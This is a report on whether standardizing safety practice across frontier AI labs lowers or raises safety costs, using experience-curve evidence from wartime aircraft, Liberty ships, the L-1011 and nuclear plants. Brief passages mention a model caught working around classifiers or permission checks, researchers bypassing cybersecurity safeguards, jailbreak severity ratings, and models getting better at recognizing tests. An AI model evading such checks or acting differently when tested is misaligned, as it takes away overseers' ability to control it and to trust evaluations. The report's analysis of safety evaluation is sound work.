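# Does standardizing safety practice across AI labs lower the cost of safety or raise it?

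## The question and the concepts it needs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and build protections against misuse. After release, they monitor how people use it and repair the protections when someone gets past them. The labs increasingly do parts of this work together by documenting shared testing methods, drafting common standards and telling each other about attacks.

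Sharing of this kind could lower or raise the cost of safety. Each release might be cheaper to make safe than the last, because the tests already exist, the staff have run them before and the protections need only adjustment. But the list of requirements might also grow with each release, because labs and governments add something after every problem and seldom take anything away. A requirement here is any test, safeguard, document or review that a law or the developer's own policy obliges it to complete before or after releasing a model. In other industries, costs fell in wartime aircraft factories and rose in American nuclear construction, and the records from both are good enough to investigate why.

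### What a lab does around a release

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do in some domain, such as biology or hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the developers in that industry association and gives a rough order for these tests. A lab may first compare the new model with one it has already assessed, and stop there if the new one is clearly weaker. If the comparison is inconclusive, the lab can check whether the model supplies a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to an attack, such as a laboratory technique a novice would lack. The most direct method is to simulate much of the attack with human participants, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. In practice, labs mix these methods and often run them in parallel.

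A safeguard is a technical or organizational measure that reduces harm from a model. One important kind is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the classifiers to pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. It also began keeping all customer traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic also monitors its own use of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

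A system card is the safety report a lab publishes with a model. The one for Fable 5.1 covers seven areas of testing and is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report. Some of this work now falls under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Staff time is an obvious cost. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Computing power is another cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public comparison of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A large lab would hardly notice that expense, but a university group would. The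 more serious problem for a large lab is that computers busy with safety work cannot serve customers or train the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) bases its calculations on a hypothetical lab that gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers.

Delay and refused requests are also costs of safety, and a lab can trade one for the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company avoided that delay, but people with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms got answers from a weaker model, a cost that would not appear in the lab's own budget.

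### What labs can share

An evaluation protocol is a written procedure for testing a model. It specifies the tasks, how the tester prompts and equips the model, the scoring, and the report. Labs that share a protocol don't each have to invent one, and they can compare their results. The protocol's details also affect the cost of testing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a study that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the testers had configured the agent.

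Labs can also share design standards, which are common specifications for safeguards and for the documents that describe them. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. It is developing the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Until companies agree on something like it, two of them can disagree about whether the same jailbreak needs an immediate response.

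Labs can also share knowledge of incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Passing on a warning takes little effort, and a lab that receives one can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, but it can also add another permanent check to its list. The other kinds of sharing could likewise lower or raise the cost of safety, since a common protocol may replace labs' private ones or be used in addition to them.

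### The experience curve and its opposite

The idea that practice makes work cheaper has a standard mathematical form. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. Costs fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and on logarithmic scales the curve became a straight line. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts how this relation later acquired several names, "experience curve" among them, and how it fitted data from shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. In symbols:

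C(x) = C(1)·x^(-b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), wherever on the curve one starts. The learning rate is the share of the cost that disappears at each doubling:

learning rate = 1 - 2^(-b)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A task that costs 100 the first time costs 80 the second time, 64 the fourth and about 51 the eighth. Reaching about 41 takes eight more repetitions. Most of the saving comes early, which helps a lab that releases only a few major models a year, provided the task stays the same for long enough.

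The x in the formula, cumulative output, is a stand-in for experience. It tends to grow as workers get quicker and engineers improve the process. The rate of production usually grows over the same period, and Mishina warns that most statistical studies can hardly tell the effect of learning from the effect of scale. In AI safety, it is also hard to decide what counts as a unit. Releases are the natural choice, but counting them is crude because it treats a small update the same as a new generation of model.

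If b is negative, so is the learning rate, and every doubling raises unit cost. A rise in unit cost as experience accumulates is called negative learning, whatever its cause. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated a learning rate of -115% for American nuclear plants, meaning cost more than doubled with each doubling of the capacity built.

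A cost ratchet is one process that could produce such a pattern. People add requirements after each problem and rarely remove any, so costs only rise. Rising costs in a heavily regulated industry do not prove that a ratchet is at work. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute the rising cost of reactor containment buildings only partly to safety regulation, and they count falling labor productivity among the major causes of cost growth. Nor does a falling total cost show that requirements have stopped accumulating. A lab could keep adding tests while its total cost fell, if learning to run the old tests faster saved more than the new ones added.

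In Fable 5's first two months, its safeguards seem to have tightened like a ratchet, then loosened. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1 and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model by about 85%. This loosening could not have happened under a strict ratchet. Still, this is one company over one summer, and customers complain about refused requests in a way they don't about redundant tests or unread chapters of safety reports.

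### Cost per unit of protection

Protection is how much a safety measure reduces risk, which is different from whether anyone carried it out. This report uses cost per unit of protection throughout, which is what a measure costs in money, delay and refused requests, divided by the risk it removes. If a lab replaces a test that costs 100 and catches eight out of ten dangerous flaws with one that costs 50 and catches two, its spending halves but the cost of each flaw caught doubles, from 12.5 to 25.

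AI testing offers many chances to save money in this way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated question sets run quickly but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, while expert-led probing takes longer and yields better evidence. Some testers say they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that short deadlines and limited access can make outside evaluations less rigorous. Quicker, more limited testing appears to lower the cost of a release. A former researcher at the evaluation group METR also told Axios that models are getting better at recognizing tests. The same test at the same price may therefore detect less than it did a year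 ago.

Spending can also yield almost no information. Anthropic tested whether a version of its September model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored in the range the company associates with a higher tier of risk. But the test appeared saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people. The company classed the result as inconclusive.

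Protection is much harder to measure than cost. When Anthropic changed its biology classifier in August, it gave the 85% figure for fallbacks but reported only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content. The change probably lowered the cost of safety, though "generally" leaves room for some loss of protection. A safeguard can also become less protective without changing. Anthropic illustrates its severity scale with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A safeguard that stopped a model from finding Log4Shell before then would have been very valuable. The same safeguard would protect nobody today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

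### Why construction and manufacturing are the comparison

Labs do not publish what it cost to make each successive model safe, and AI safety practice is only a few years old. Builders and manufacturers have much longer records. Mishina used monthly data on the labor hours needed to build B-17 bombers, which fell by 27.9% with every doubling of cumulative production. Eash-Gates and colleagues had the overnight cost, meaning the cost without interest, of 107 nuclear plants. Similar records exist for the Liberty ships, the standard American cargo vessels of the Second World War. In all these cases, people built repeatedly to a common design, and saving money in the wrong place could kill someone.

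One limit of the comparison is that software costs almost nothing to copy. A lab can send another lab a test suite or a set of classifier rules in minutes, whereas a shipyard cannot send its welders' skill to another yard. Experience should therefore spread further between AI companies than it did between factories. But whoever runs a test must pay for the computing each time, and some ingredients lose their value when they spread. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. Once many people know about such a vulnerability, it no longer tests whether a model can find one unaided.

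The other difference works against the labs, because their product changes with every release. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 and then built more than 6,800 of them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 in November. Each new model may have abilities that the old tests cannot measure, and when a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, developers have to build a harder one. Some of the work carries over. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic could draw on its assessment of Fable 5 because Opus 5 was no more capable overall. Developers cannot rely on an earlier assessment in this way when a new model is more capable than all previous ones.

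## How experience lowers cost, and when the saving is false

### From repetition to lower cost

By Wright's 1936 figures, the cost of an airplane fell by about 20% each time output doubled. Wright attributed this partly to workers becoming more proficient and fewer changes disrupting their work. A factory could also spread the time spent setting up machines and fixtures over more airplanes, and it could hire less skilled people as it added tools and standardized its procedures. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had explained the output of pin factories in nearly the same terms in 1776, and Smith was describing the advantages of size rather than experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, adds that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations clearly involves an organization learning anything.

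The percentage comes in more than one form. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes an "80% curve" for aircraft, which is a learning rate of 20% applied to the labor for each successive airplane. Other analysts apply the percentage to the average cost of all units so far. In an example in *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the cost-estimating guidance from GAO, the US federal auditor, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the first 20 cost $90. The second 10 must have cost $80 each on average, so a buyer who used the $90 average as the price of the next unit would pay too much.

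Neither version of the curve explains what people in the factory did differently. Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle is unusually well documented on this point because the Army Air Forces interviewed the company's managers for a report in 1946. Airframes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316.

Mishina doubts that workers getting faster with practice accounts for much of the fall in hours per airframe. Many of the skilled men who built the early B-17s had enlisted or become supervisors. By early 1944 the plant employed 16,000 women, most of whom had worked in a factory for only a year or two. New machinery does not explain the fall either, because Boeing had 96% of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1942 and hours per airframe kept falling long after that.

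The big change was in how work moved through the plant. Assembly took about 80% of the labor, much of it spent reworking parts that didn't fit. When a machine broke down, a worker might finish the job with a hand tool to stay on schedule, leaving assemblers down the line with a part that was slightly the wrong size. Boeing reduced such errors with templates, production drawings and better procedures. It also split the airframe into more, smaller subassemblies so that more people could work on one airplane without getting in each other's way. The average time an airplane spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. Boeing had equipped the plant to produce 75 airplanes a month, and in March 1944 it delivered 362.

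This reorganization also required office staff. Boeing's production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes people working on another bomber, the B-29. Planners are not direct workers, so the hours per airframe exclude their time. Some of the saving in labor was therefore work moved from the shop floor to the office, but far too little to cancel a fall of almost 90%.

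Mishina concludes that the plant learned by producing faster than it ever had, rather than by repeating what it could already do. The plant's highest monthly output to date predicts its labor hours better than the total number of airplanes built does. When Boeing cut production in late 1944, hours per airframe rose to 21,357, even though the total number built was still growing. If this is right in general, an AI lab that runs the same test on every release will learn little after the first few. It would learn more from having to test twice as many models in the same time.

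But the B-17 may not be typical. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not hold across their much larger collection of wartime products. They use Ford's M-20 armored car as an illustration. Its output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling.

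### The Liberty ships

Sixteen American shipyards built 2,699 Liberty ships during World War II, all but 119 of them to the same cargo design. Economists have treated the program as the classic case of learning by doing, meaning improvement that comes from production itself. The growth economist Robert Lucas called it the best evidence he knew on the subject.

Traditional shipbuilders assemble the hull on the ways, the berths from which the ship is launched, so the number of ways limits how many ships a yard can build at once. The Liberty yards made the work easier by welding large sections in prefabrication areas inland, where they could hold steel plates at an angle that suited a welder or an automatic welding machine. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. This saved labor and freed the ways sooner for the next ship.

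Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected the yards' own records. At the four largest, the thousands of labor hours for a ship were:

| Yard | First Liberty ship | Record | Last Liberty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735 | 406 | 475 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 302 | 352 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 412 | 465 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 294 | 530 |

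Every yard greatly reduced the labor it needed to build a Liberty ship, but each yard's last ship took more labor than its best one. At the Oregon yard, the last ship took 80% more. Experience accumulated steadily, so it cannot explain the increase.

Searle, who brought these productivity gains to economists' attention in 1945, found that labor hours per ship fell by between 12% and 24% with each doubling of a yard's output. In 1965 Rapping tried to separate experience from the other things that help a yard produce more. Using data from 15 yards, he estimated an equation of this form:

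y = A·e^(λt)·W^α·L^β·Y^γ

Here y is the tonnage a yard delivered in a month, W the number of ways, L the hours of labor and Y the yard's cumulative output. A is a constant, and the term e^(λt) captures any progress that comes with time alone. The exponent γ, which measures the effect of experience, averaged 0.23 across Rapping's six regressions, so a yard with twice the experience could produce about 17% more with the same labor and number of ways. Calendar time had no significant effect.

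The weak point is W. Rapping had no data on the yards' equipment, so he used the number of ways instead. That number hardly changed at any one yard, but the equipment around the ways changed a great deal. At Calship, the initial plans for 14 ways and their supporting facilities accounted for only a third of the investment the government eventually approved. In January 1942, after the yard had started 19 ships, the government approved more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding equipment. In June, after the yard had started 50, it approved cranes that could lift larger sections. Calship's equipment and its count of ships grew together, so a regression that leaves out the equipment will include the equipment's effect in its estimate of the effect of experience.

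Calship's last Liberty ship took 73% less labor than its first but cost only 29% less, $2.7 million against $3.8 million. Over the 336 Liberty ships the yard built, labor per ship fell about 14% each time the yard's total output doubled, while cost per ship fell only about 4%. The comparison is rough because wages rose during the war and Calship built its first ships in a half-finished yard. The unfinished yard affects the labor figures too. In the 1997 draft, Thompson estimated that the low productivity of the first dozen or so ships could explain perhaps half of the improvement over the war.

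A defender of learning by doing could reply that managers knew which equipment to buy only because they had already built ships. An admiral at the Maritime Commission, which ran the program, told Congress that extra spending often came from people thinking of something new they wanted. Thompson answers that Calship's major investments followed directly from new government orders, such as its January 1942 contract for 109 more ships. Those orders explain when the yard bought its equipment, but experience may still have taught the managers what to ask for. If so, some of the benefit of the new cranes should be credited to learning.

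In the draft, Thompson concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain at Calship. Thompson was less sceptical in the paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2001, which is the better guide to the size of the effect. Without the new data on capital, a doubling of experience appeared to raise output by 41%. With capital included, the gain was about 22%, which is still large. A yard that gets 22% more ships from the same labor and equipment uses about 18% less of both for each ship, close to the figure Wright found for airplanes. But the uncorrected estimate would have nearly doubled the extra output expected from practice alone.

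The records also made it possible to check whether the later ships were as good as the early ones. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and the yards paid welders extra for fast work. Using Coast Guard records, Thompson found that more than 13% of the fleet, over 350 ships, developed hull fractures, some of which endangered the crew's lives. Ships that a yard had built faster were more likely to fracture, as one would expect if poor supervision and hurried welding were to blame.

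Yet in the published paper, the loss of quality accounts for only about 5% of the measured growth in productivity. This is a minor correction to the cost figures, but it doesn't measure the harm a fracture could do to the people on board. Labor records adjusted for quality could have shown the program to be almost as efficient as before, while about one ship in eight had cracks in its hull. For a safety measure, the fractures would matter more than the 5%, because a small saving isn't worth losing much of the protection.

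The B-17 seems to have done better. Army representatives inspected each airplane before accepting it, and Mishina found no complaints about quality in the sources. The later versions also carried more armament and were, if anything, harder to assemble. An absence of complaints is weaker evidence than a count of fractures, but many of these airplanes came back from combat badly damaged with their crews alive.

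### Separating experience from time

A firm can measure quality and capital correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about experience. Suppose its costs fall by 5% a year only because materials and machinery are improving everywhere, while its output grows by 20% a year. Its cumulative output then doubles in a little under four years, and its costs fall by about 18% in that time. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output will find a learning rate of 18%, even though none of the saving came from the firm's experience.

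Causation can also run in reverse. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so the manufacturer gains experience because costs fell. Both problems affect most industries, because output tends to grow smoothly for years, which makes cumulative output look almost exactly like a trend over time.

Lafond and colleagues saw a way around this in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting and paid much less attention to price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output shot up, leveled off and then fell, sometimes within months, so experience and time no longer moved in step. The study assumes that unit cost follows this equation:

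c = c₀·Z^(-b)·e^(-at)

Z is cumulative output. The exponent b measures how much cost falls with experience, and a measures how much it falls each month regardless. The researchers then compared changes in cost with changes in experience, using three sets of records. For the unit costs and the contract prices, but not for the labor hours, they added an estimate of what manufacturers had produced before the war. Converted into learning rates, their results are:

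| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs: 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: 7 War Department series | 12% | 7% | 54% |

When considered together, experience and time each explain roughly half of the decline in costs. Crediting experience with the whole decline would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two. The uncorrected Liberty estimate was off by a similar amount, though for a different reason.

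Experience accounts for the largest share of improvement in the labor data, which also show the fastest improvement. Most of those series come from aircraft plants, where productivity was rising unusually quickly. Lafond and colleagues also suggest that new machinery may have reduced labor more than total cost, which would be consistent with the gap between hours and dollars at Calship. The unit cost data cover a much wider range of products, from all categories of war materiel, but include only two observations for each.

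The contract price result is the least secure of the three. The main estimate excludes the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. When the researchers allowed each remaining branch its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the new estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original one. The labor results held under the same test. Changing the assumptions about prewar experience usually increased the share attributed to time, but that share could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

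"Time" in this analysis covers everything that did not depend on making more of a particular product, including better machinery and ideas from other industries. The data are not detailed enough to separate these from each other, or to separate practice on the job from research that grew along with production. Most of the products also kept a fixed design. Lafond and colleagues warn that this limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs, and AI models are an extreme case of such products.

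A saving on one product can also coincide with losses elsewhere. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, in the *Economic History Review*, reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, the same years in which the Liberty yards and the B-17 plant made their great gains. It argues that the emphasis on learning by doing has obscured the harm that the war did to productivity. Similarly, each of a lab's established safety tests could get cheaper while switching people to new tests costs the lab more than it saves on the old ones.

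### Three checks on a claim of learning

Anyone who claims that experience has made work cheaper should be able to say whether quality stayed constant, whether the cost figure includes capital, and whether the cost would have fallen without the experience.

Quality has to be measured independently of the people cutting the cost. A shipyard's labor records would not have revealed a cracked hull, so Thompson needed the Coast Guard's files. Similarly, a lab's records of staff time and computing don't show how much protection its safety work provides. The lab could check whether a cheaper evaluation is as good as the old one by running both on a model it already knows has a dangerous ability. If the cheaper version misses the ability, the saving is false, however much experience went into it.

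Leaving out capital makes a real saving look too large. Suppose a lab cuts the staff time for an evaluation from 100 days to 50, after spending the equivalent of 40 days on software to automate the tests. It saves 10 days on that release, and 50 on the next if the software still works on the new model. Calship could reuse its new cranes because the ship design barely changed, but a lab can be less sure that its software will keep working. If testers spend fewer hours because a new coordinating team spends more, as happened on a large scale at Boeing, the calculation should also include that team's time.

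Whether experience lowers costs is the hardest question to answer from inside one organization, because nobody can observe the same lab without its history. It helps to look for changes in workload that were unrelated to the lab's own efficiency. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) did this for American aircraft plants. Ordinary learning-curve regressions on these plants showed clear signs of reverse causation, since the government tended to send orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand at each plant from the total output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, at all other plants in the country. Military strategy, rather than any one plant's efficiency, determined how much of each type was built.

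In the average plant, 1% more demand raised output from the same inputs by about a third of a percent, after allowing for how intensively the plant used its equipment. The gains over the following year were 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already running close to capacity when the war began. Those plants were more likely to respond by adopting production-line methods and sending work to outside suppliers, and they controlled absenteeism better. This supports Mishina's view that pressure to produce more matters as well as repetition. It also suggests that managers with time and staff to spare may not take the opportunities to improve that experience creates.

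A saving can be real, and pass the checks on quality and capital, without coming from experience. In that case, more repetition will not necessarily save more. If a lab's testing bill falls only because the price of running AI models has dropped, a lab new to the test would also pay less, so the fall is not evidence for a common protocol.

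## How experience is lost, and how much passes between firms

In an ordinary experience curve, an airplane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. But firms lose people, and the people who stay get rusty at tasks they seldom do. Economists call both kinds of loss organizational forgetting. Retention is the share of an organization's accumulated experience that is still useful after a given time. If a lab's retention is low, practice will lower its costs much less than an ordinary experience curve suggests.

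A lab can also gain from experience it did not accumulate itself. A spillover is the part of the experience gained at one firm, or on one product, that lowers costs for another. The case for shared safety practice depends heavily on how large spillovers are. Economists have estimated spillovers and retention in aircraft plants and shipyards, and they disagree sharply about how much experience is retained.

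### Lockheed's L-1011

The best-known estimate of retention comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. Its output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, as airlines' orders rose and fell with the economy and McDonnell Douglas sold a very similar airplane. This variation makes forgetting easier to detect than in military programs, which usually run at a steady pace. When production is steady, fast learning with some forgetting produces much the same curve as slower learning with none.

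Lockheed gave Benkard the direct labor hours for each aircraft, with complete figures for the first 238. Up to number 112, the hours follow a classic experience curve, falling about 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Number 112, built in the program's fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours climbed to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. By then the company had more experience than ever, as measured by cumulative output, but it needed far more labor per airplane than it had a few years before.

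Benkard therefore replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks a little every month:

E(t) = δ·E(t-1) + q(t-1)

E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t-1) is the number of aircraft completed in the month before, and δ is monthly retention. If δ is 1, the firm loses nothing and E is just cumulative output. Labor per aircraft, L, depends on this stock in the familiar way:

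L = A·E^(-b)

Benkard also tried a term for the rate of production, which made little difference. The estimate of δ was 0.96. Compounded over twelve months, that is 0.61, so a firm that stopped building for a year would keep only 61% of its experience. It would lose half in about 17 months.

The estimate of b was 0.63, which means that labor falls by 35% to 40% when the stock of experience doubles. This is steeper than Wright's curve, but a stock that leaks is harder to double. If a factory builds q aircraft every month, its monthly loss of experience eventually equals its monthly gain, and the stock stops growing at:

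E = q/(1 - δ) = 25q

At Lockheed's retention rate, then, a steady producer's experience never exceeds about 25 months' worth of output, however long it has been in business. Labor per aircraft levels off too. To lower it further, the firm has to build faster. Benkard used the estimates to work out how much labor Lockheed would have needed under other production schedules:

| Schedule | Average labor per aircraft (thousand hours) |
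|---|---|
| Actual production | 381.5 |
| Steady 20 a year, same mix of versions | 385.1 |
| Steady 20 a year, one version only | 373.7 |
| Steady 40 a year, one version only | 324.6 |

In Benkard's model, doubling the pace of production would have saved 13% of the labor on a single version, because a faster producer has less time to forget. Mishina also found that pace mattered at the B-17 plant, but attributed this to the pressure of producing more than the plant ever had.

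The table also shows a cost of variety. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors, and a different galley and cargo compartment. Benkard gave the older versions and the -500 separate stocks of experience and let each benefit from the other:

E₁(t) = δ·E₁(t-1) + q₁(t-1) + λ·q₅₀₀(t-1)

The subscript 1 marks the older versions, and a matching equation covers the -500. The new term, λ, is the spillover of experience between them. It would be 1 if building a -500 taught Lockheed as much about the older versions as building another of those did. Benkard estimated it at 0.70, so about 30% of the experience did not carry over between two versions of one airplane made in the same plants. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labor than one more of the old version would have taken. Making both versions in equal numbers would have kept labor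 about 11% higher for as long as Lockheed did so. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different airplane.

### Competing explanations for the rise

Neither a strike nor idle workers seems to explain the second peak in Lockheed's labor hours per aircraft. Lockheed's machinists went on strike for the last three months of 1977, but the company was building very few aircraft at the time, and the peak came more than two years later. When Benkard added the strike to the equations, it explained almost nothing. If the cause had been idle workers kept on the payroll during the slump, labor per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but it peaked when output had recovered.

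That timing also counts against economies of scale as the explanation. Labor per aircraft fell as production sped up in the first half of the program, but in the second half labor per aircraft and the production rate rose together. The burden of building two versions at once fits the data better, but it would have raised labor per aircraft when the -500 arrived and then kept it there. Instead, each -500 took more labor than the last for about two years. Adding forgetting to the ordinary experience curve removed more than three quarters of its squared error, and letting experience carry over only partly between versions improved the fit again.

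Benkard attributes the forgetting to turnover, made worse by a clause in the union contract. When a job opened up, a more senior worker could claim it, and Lockheed then had to fill that worker's old job from inside the company. One vacancy could move as many as ten people. When Lockheed started hiring again after the slump, it had to retrain many of its existing workers along with the new ones. Managers evidently thought the clause was expensive, because their failed attempt to get rid of it brought on the 1977 strike.

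This explanation is plausible, but Benkard had no record of who left or changed jobs. He inferred lost experience from the dates on which Lockheed finished its airplanes, so any other problem that arose when production sped up could look like forgetting.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that this is what happened. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?* that their model includes strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance, whose owners may ask the manufacturer to take parts from unfinished airplanes. The model follows the MD-80's costs closely, even through a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. When applied to the L-1011, it gives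 forgetting a much smaller role, although the researchers had to use a substitute for Lockheed's records of parts shortages, which were not available.

They also compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. This shows that an assembly line can recover from a short break, but it is weak evidence about the effects of turnover. Many workers never return after a layoff, but the same people come back after a strike, and managers stay in practice by doing the strikers' jobs in the meantime.

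The parts shortages are a more serious objection. A company speeding up production will be short of parts and full of new workers at the same time, and Benkard had data on neither. If shortages caused some of the rise in labor, Lockheed retained more than 61% of its experience a year. I therefore treat Benkard's 61% as a low estimate.

Estimates of forgetting at the Liberty shipyards have fallen even further. Earlier studies of wartime shipyards and service franchises estimated that firms retained 75% to 85% of their experience from month to month, which Benkard calculated would leave only 5% to 15% after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none.

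The new data let Thompson account for what each yard was building at the time. Calship's history suggests why this matters. In mid-1943 the yard built 30 emergency tankers, which official counts include among its Liberty ships, and its labor hours per ship fluctuated during that work. An analyst who took the tankers for ordinary cargo ships could easily mistake the effect of a new product for a loss of experience.

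So the evidence supports some forgetting at Lockheed and perhaps none in the shipyards. One likely reason for the difference is that much of Lockheed's knowledge was in the heads of workers who might leave, because a worker could spend four weeks on a single assembly and so rarely repeated some tasks. At Boeing's B-17 plant, more of the knowledge was in templates, drawings and procedures that the next person could use.

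Firms in Lockheed's industry also protected experience by changing as little as possible. Executives told Benkard that any disruption to workers' routines could set productivity back, even one meant to improve efficiency. Avoiding change keeps costs down while the product stays the same. In safety work, it could also give people a reason to keep using a test they are good at running, even after it has stopped detecting much.

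Organizations can lose quality as well as speed, and a loss of quality would not appear in labor hours. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and finds that some of the gains wore off. According to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*, forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains that came from learning by doing.

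Attention to safety may fade in the same way. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* presents a theoretical model of organizations that concentrate on safety after a serious error and then gradually stop. If the model is right, it could help explain why safety costs ratchet up. A requirement can remain long after the people who understood its purpose have left, because their successors are reluctant to remove a check without knowing what it is for.

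### What passed between the shipyards

The Liberty program is also a good place to look for spillovers, since so many yards were building the same ship at once. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, used new data on wartime shipbuilding to estimate how much yards learned from their own work and how much from each other. They found that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than the yards' own experience, but that the spillover from one yard to another was small.

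These findings are compatible because there were many yards. Economists often describe spillovers with a number called Spence's theta, the fraction of other firms' output that counts toward a firm's own experience. At a theta of 1, a yard learns as much from a ship built across the country as from one of its own, while at 0 it learns only from its own ships.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 16 yards have each built 100 ships and that theta is 0.1, so a yard learns a tenth as much from another yard's ship as from its own. Each yard has 100 ships' worth of experience from its own work and another 150 from the 1,500 ships built by the other 15 yards. Most of its useful experience therefore comes from outside. If there were just two yards, the other one would add only 10 ships' worth.

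Economists usually worry that spillovers will discourage firms from investing in learning, because competitors share the benefit. Thornton and Thompson conclude that this problem may have been modest. When theta is small, no single competitor gains much from what a firm learns.

The yards had unusual help in learning from one another. Vice Admiral Vickery, vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, traveled from yard to yard and told each one what the others were doing better. Thompson cites these visits as a possible source of spillovers in investment, because Vickery often suggested what equipment a yard should buy. The Commission was also well placed to know which yards were worth copying, because it required an itemized bill for every ship every fifteen days and had its own auditors at the yards. Nobody has measured how much of the spillover came through Vickery or the auditors, but few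 industries have a customer who can see every producer's costs and has no reason to keep the best methods secret.

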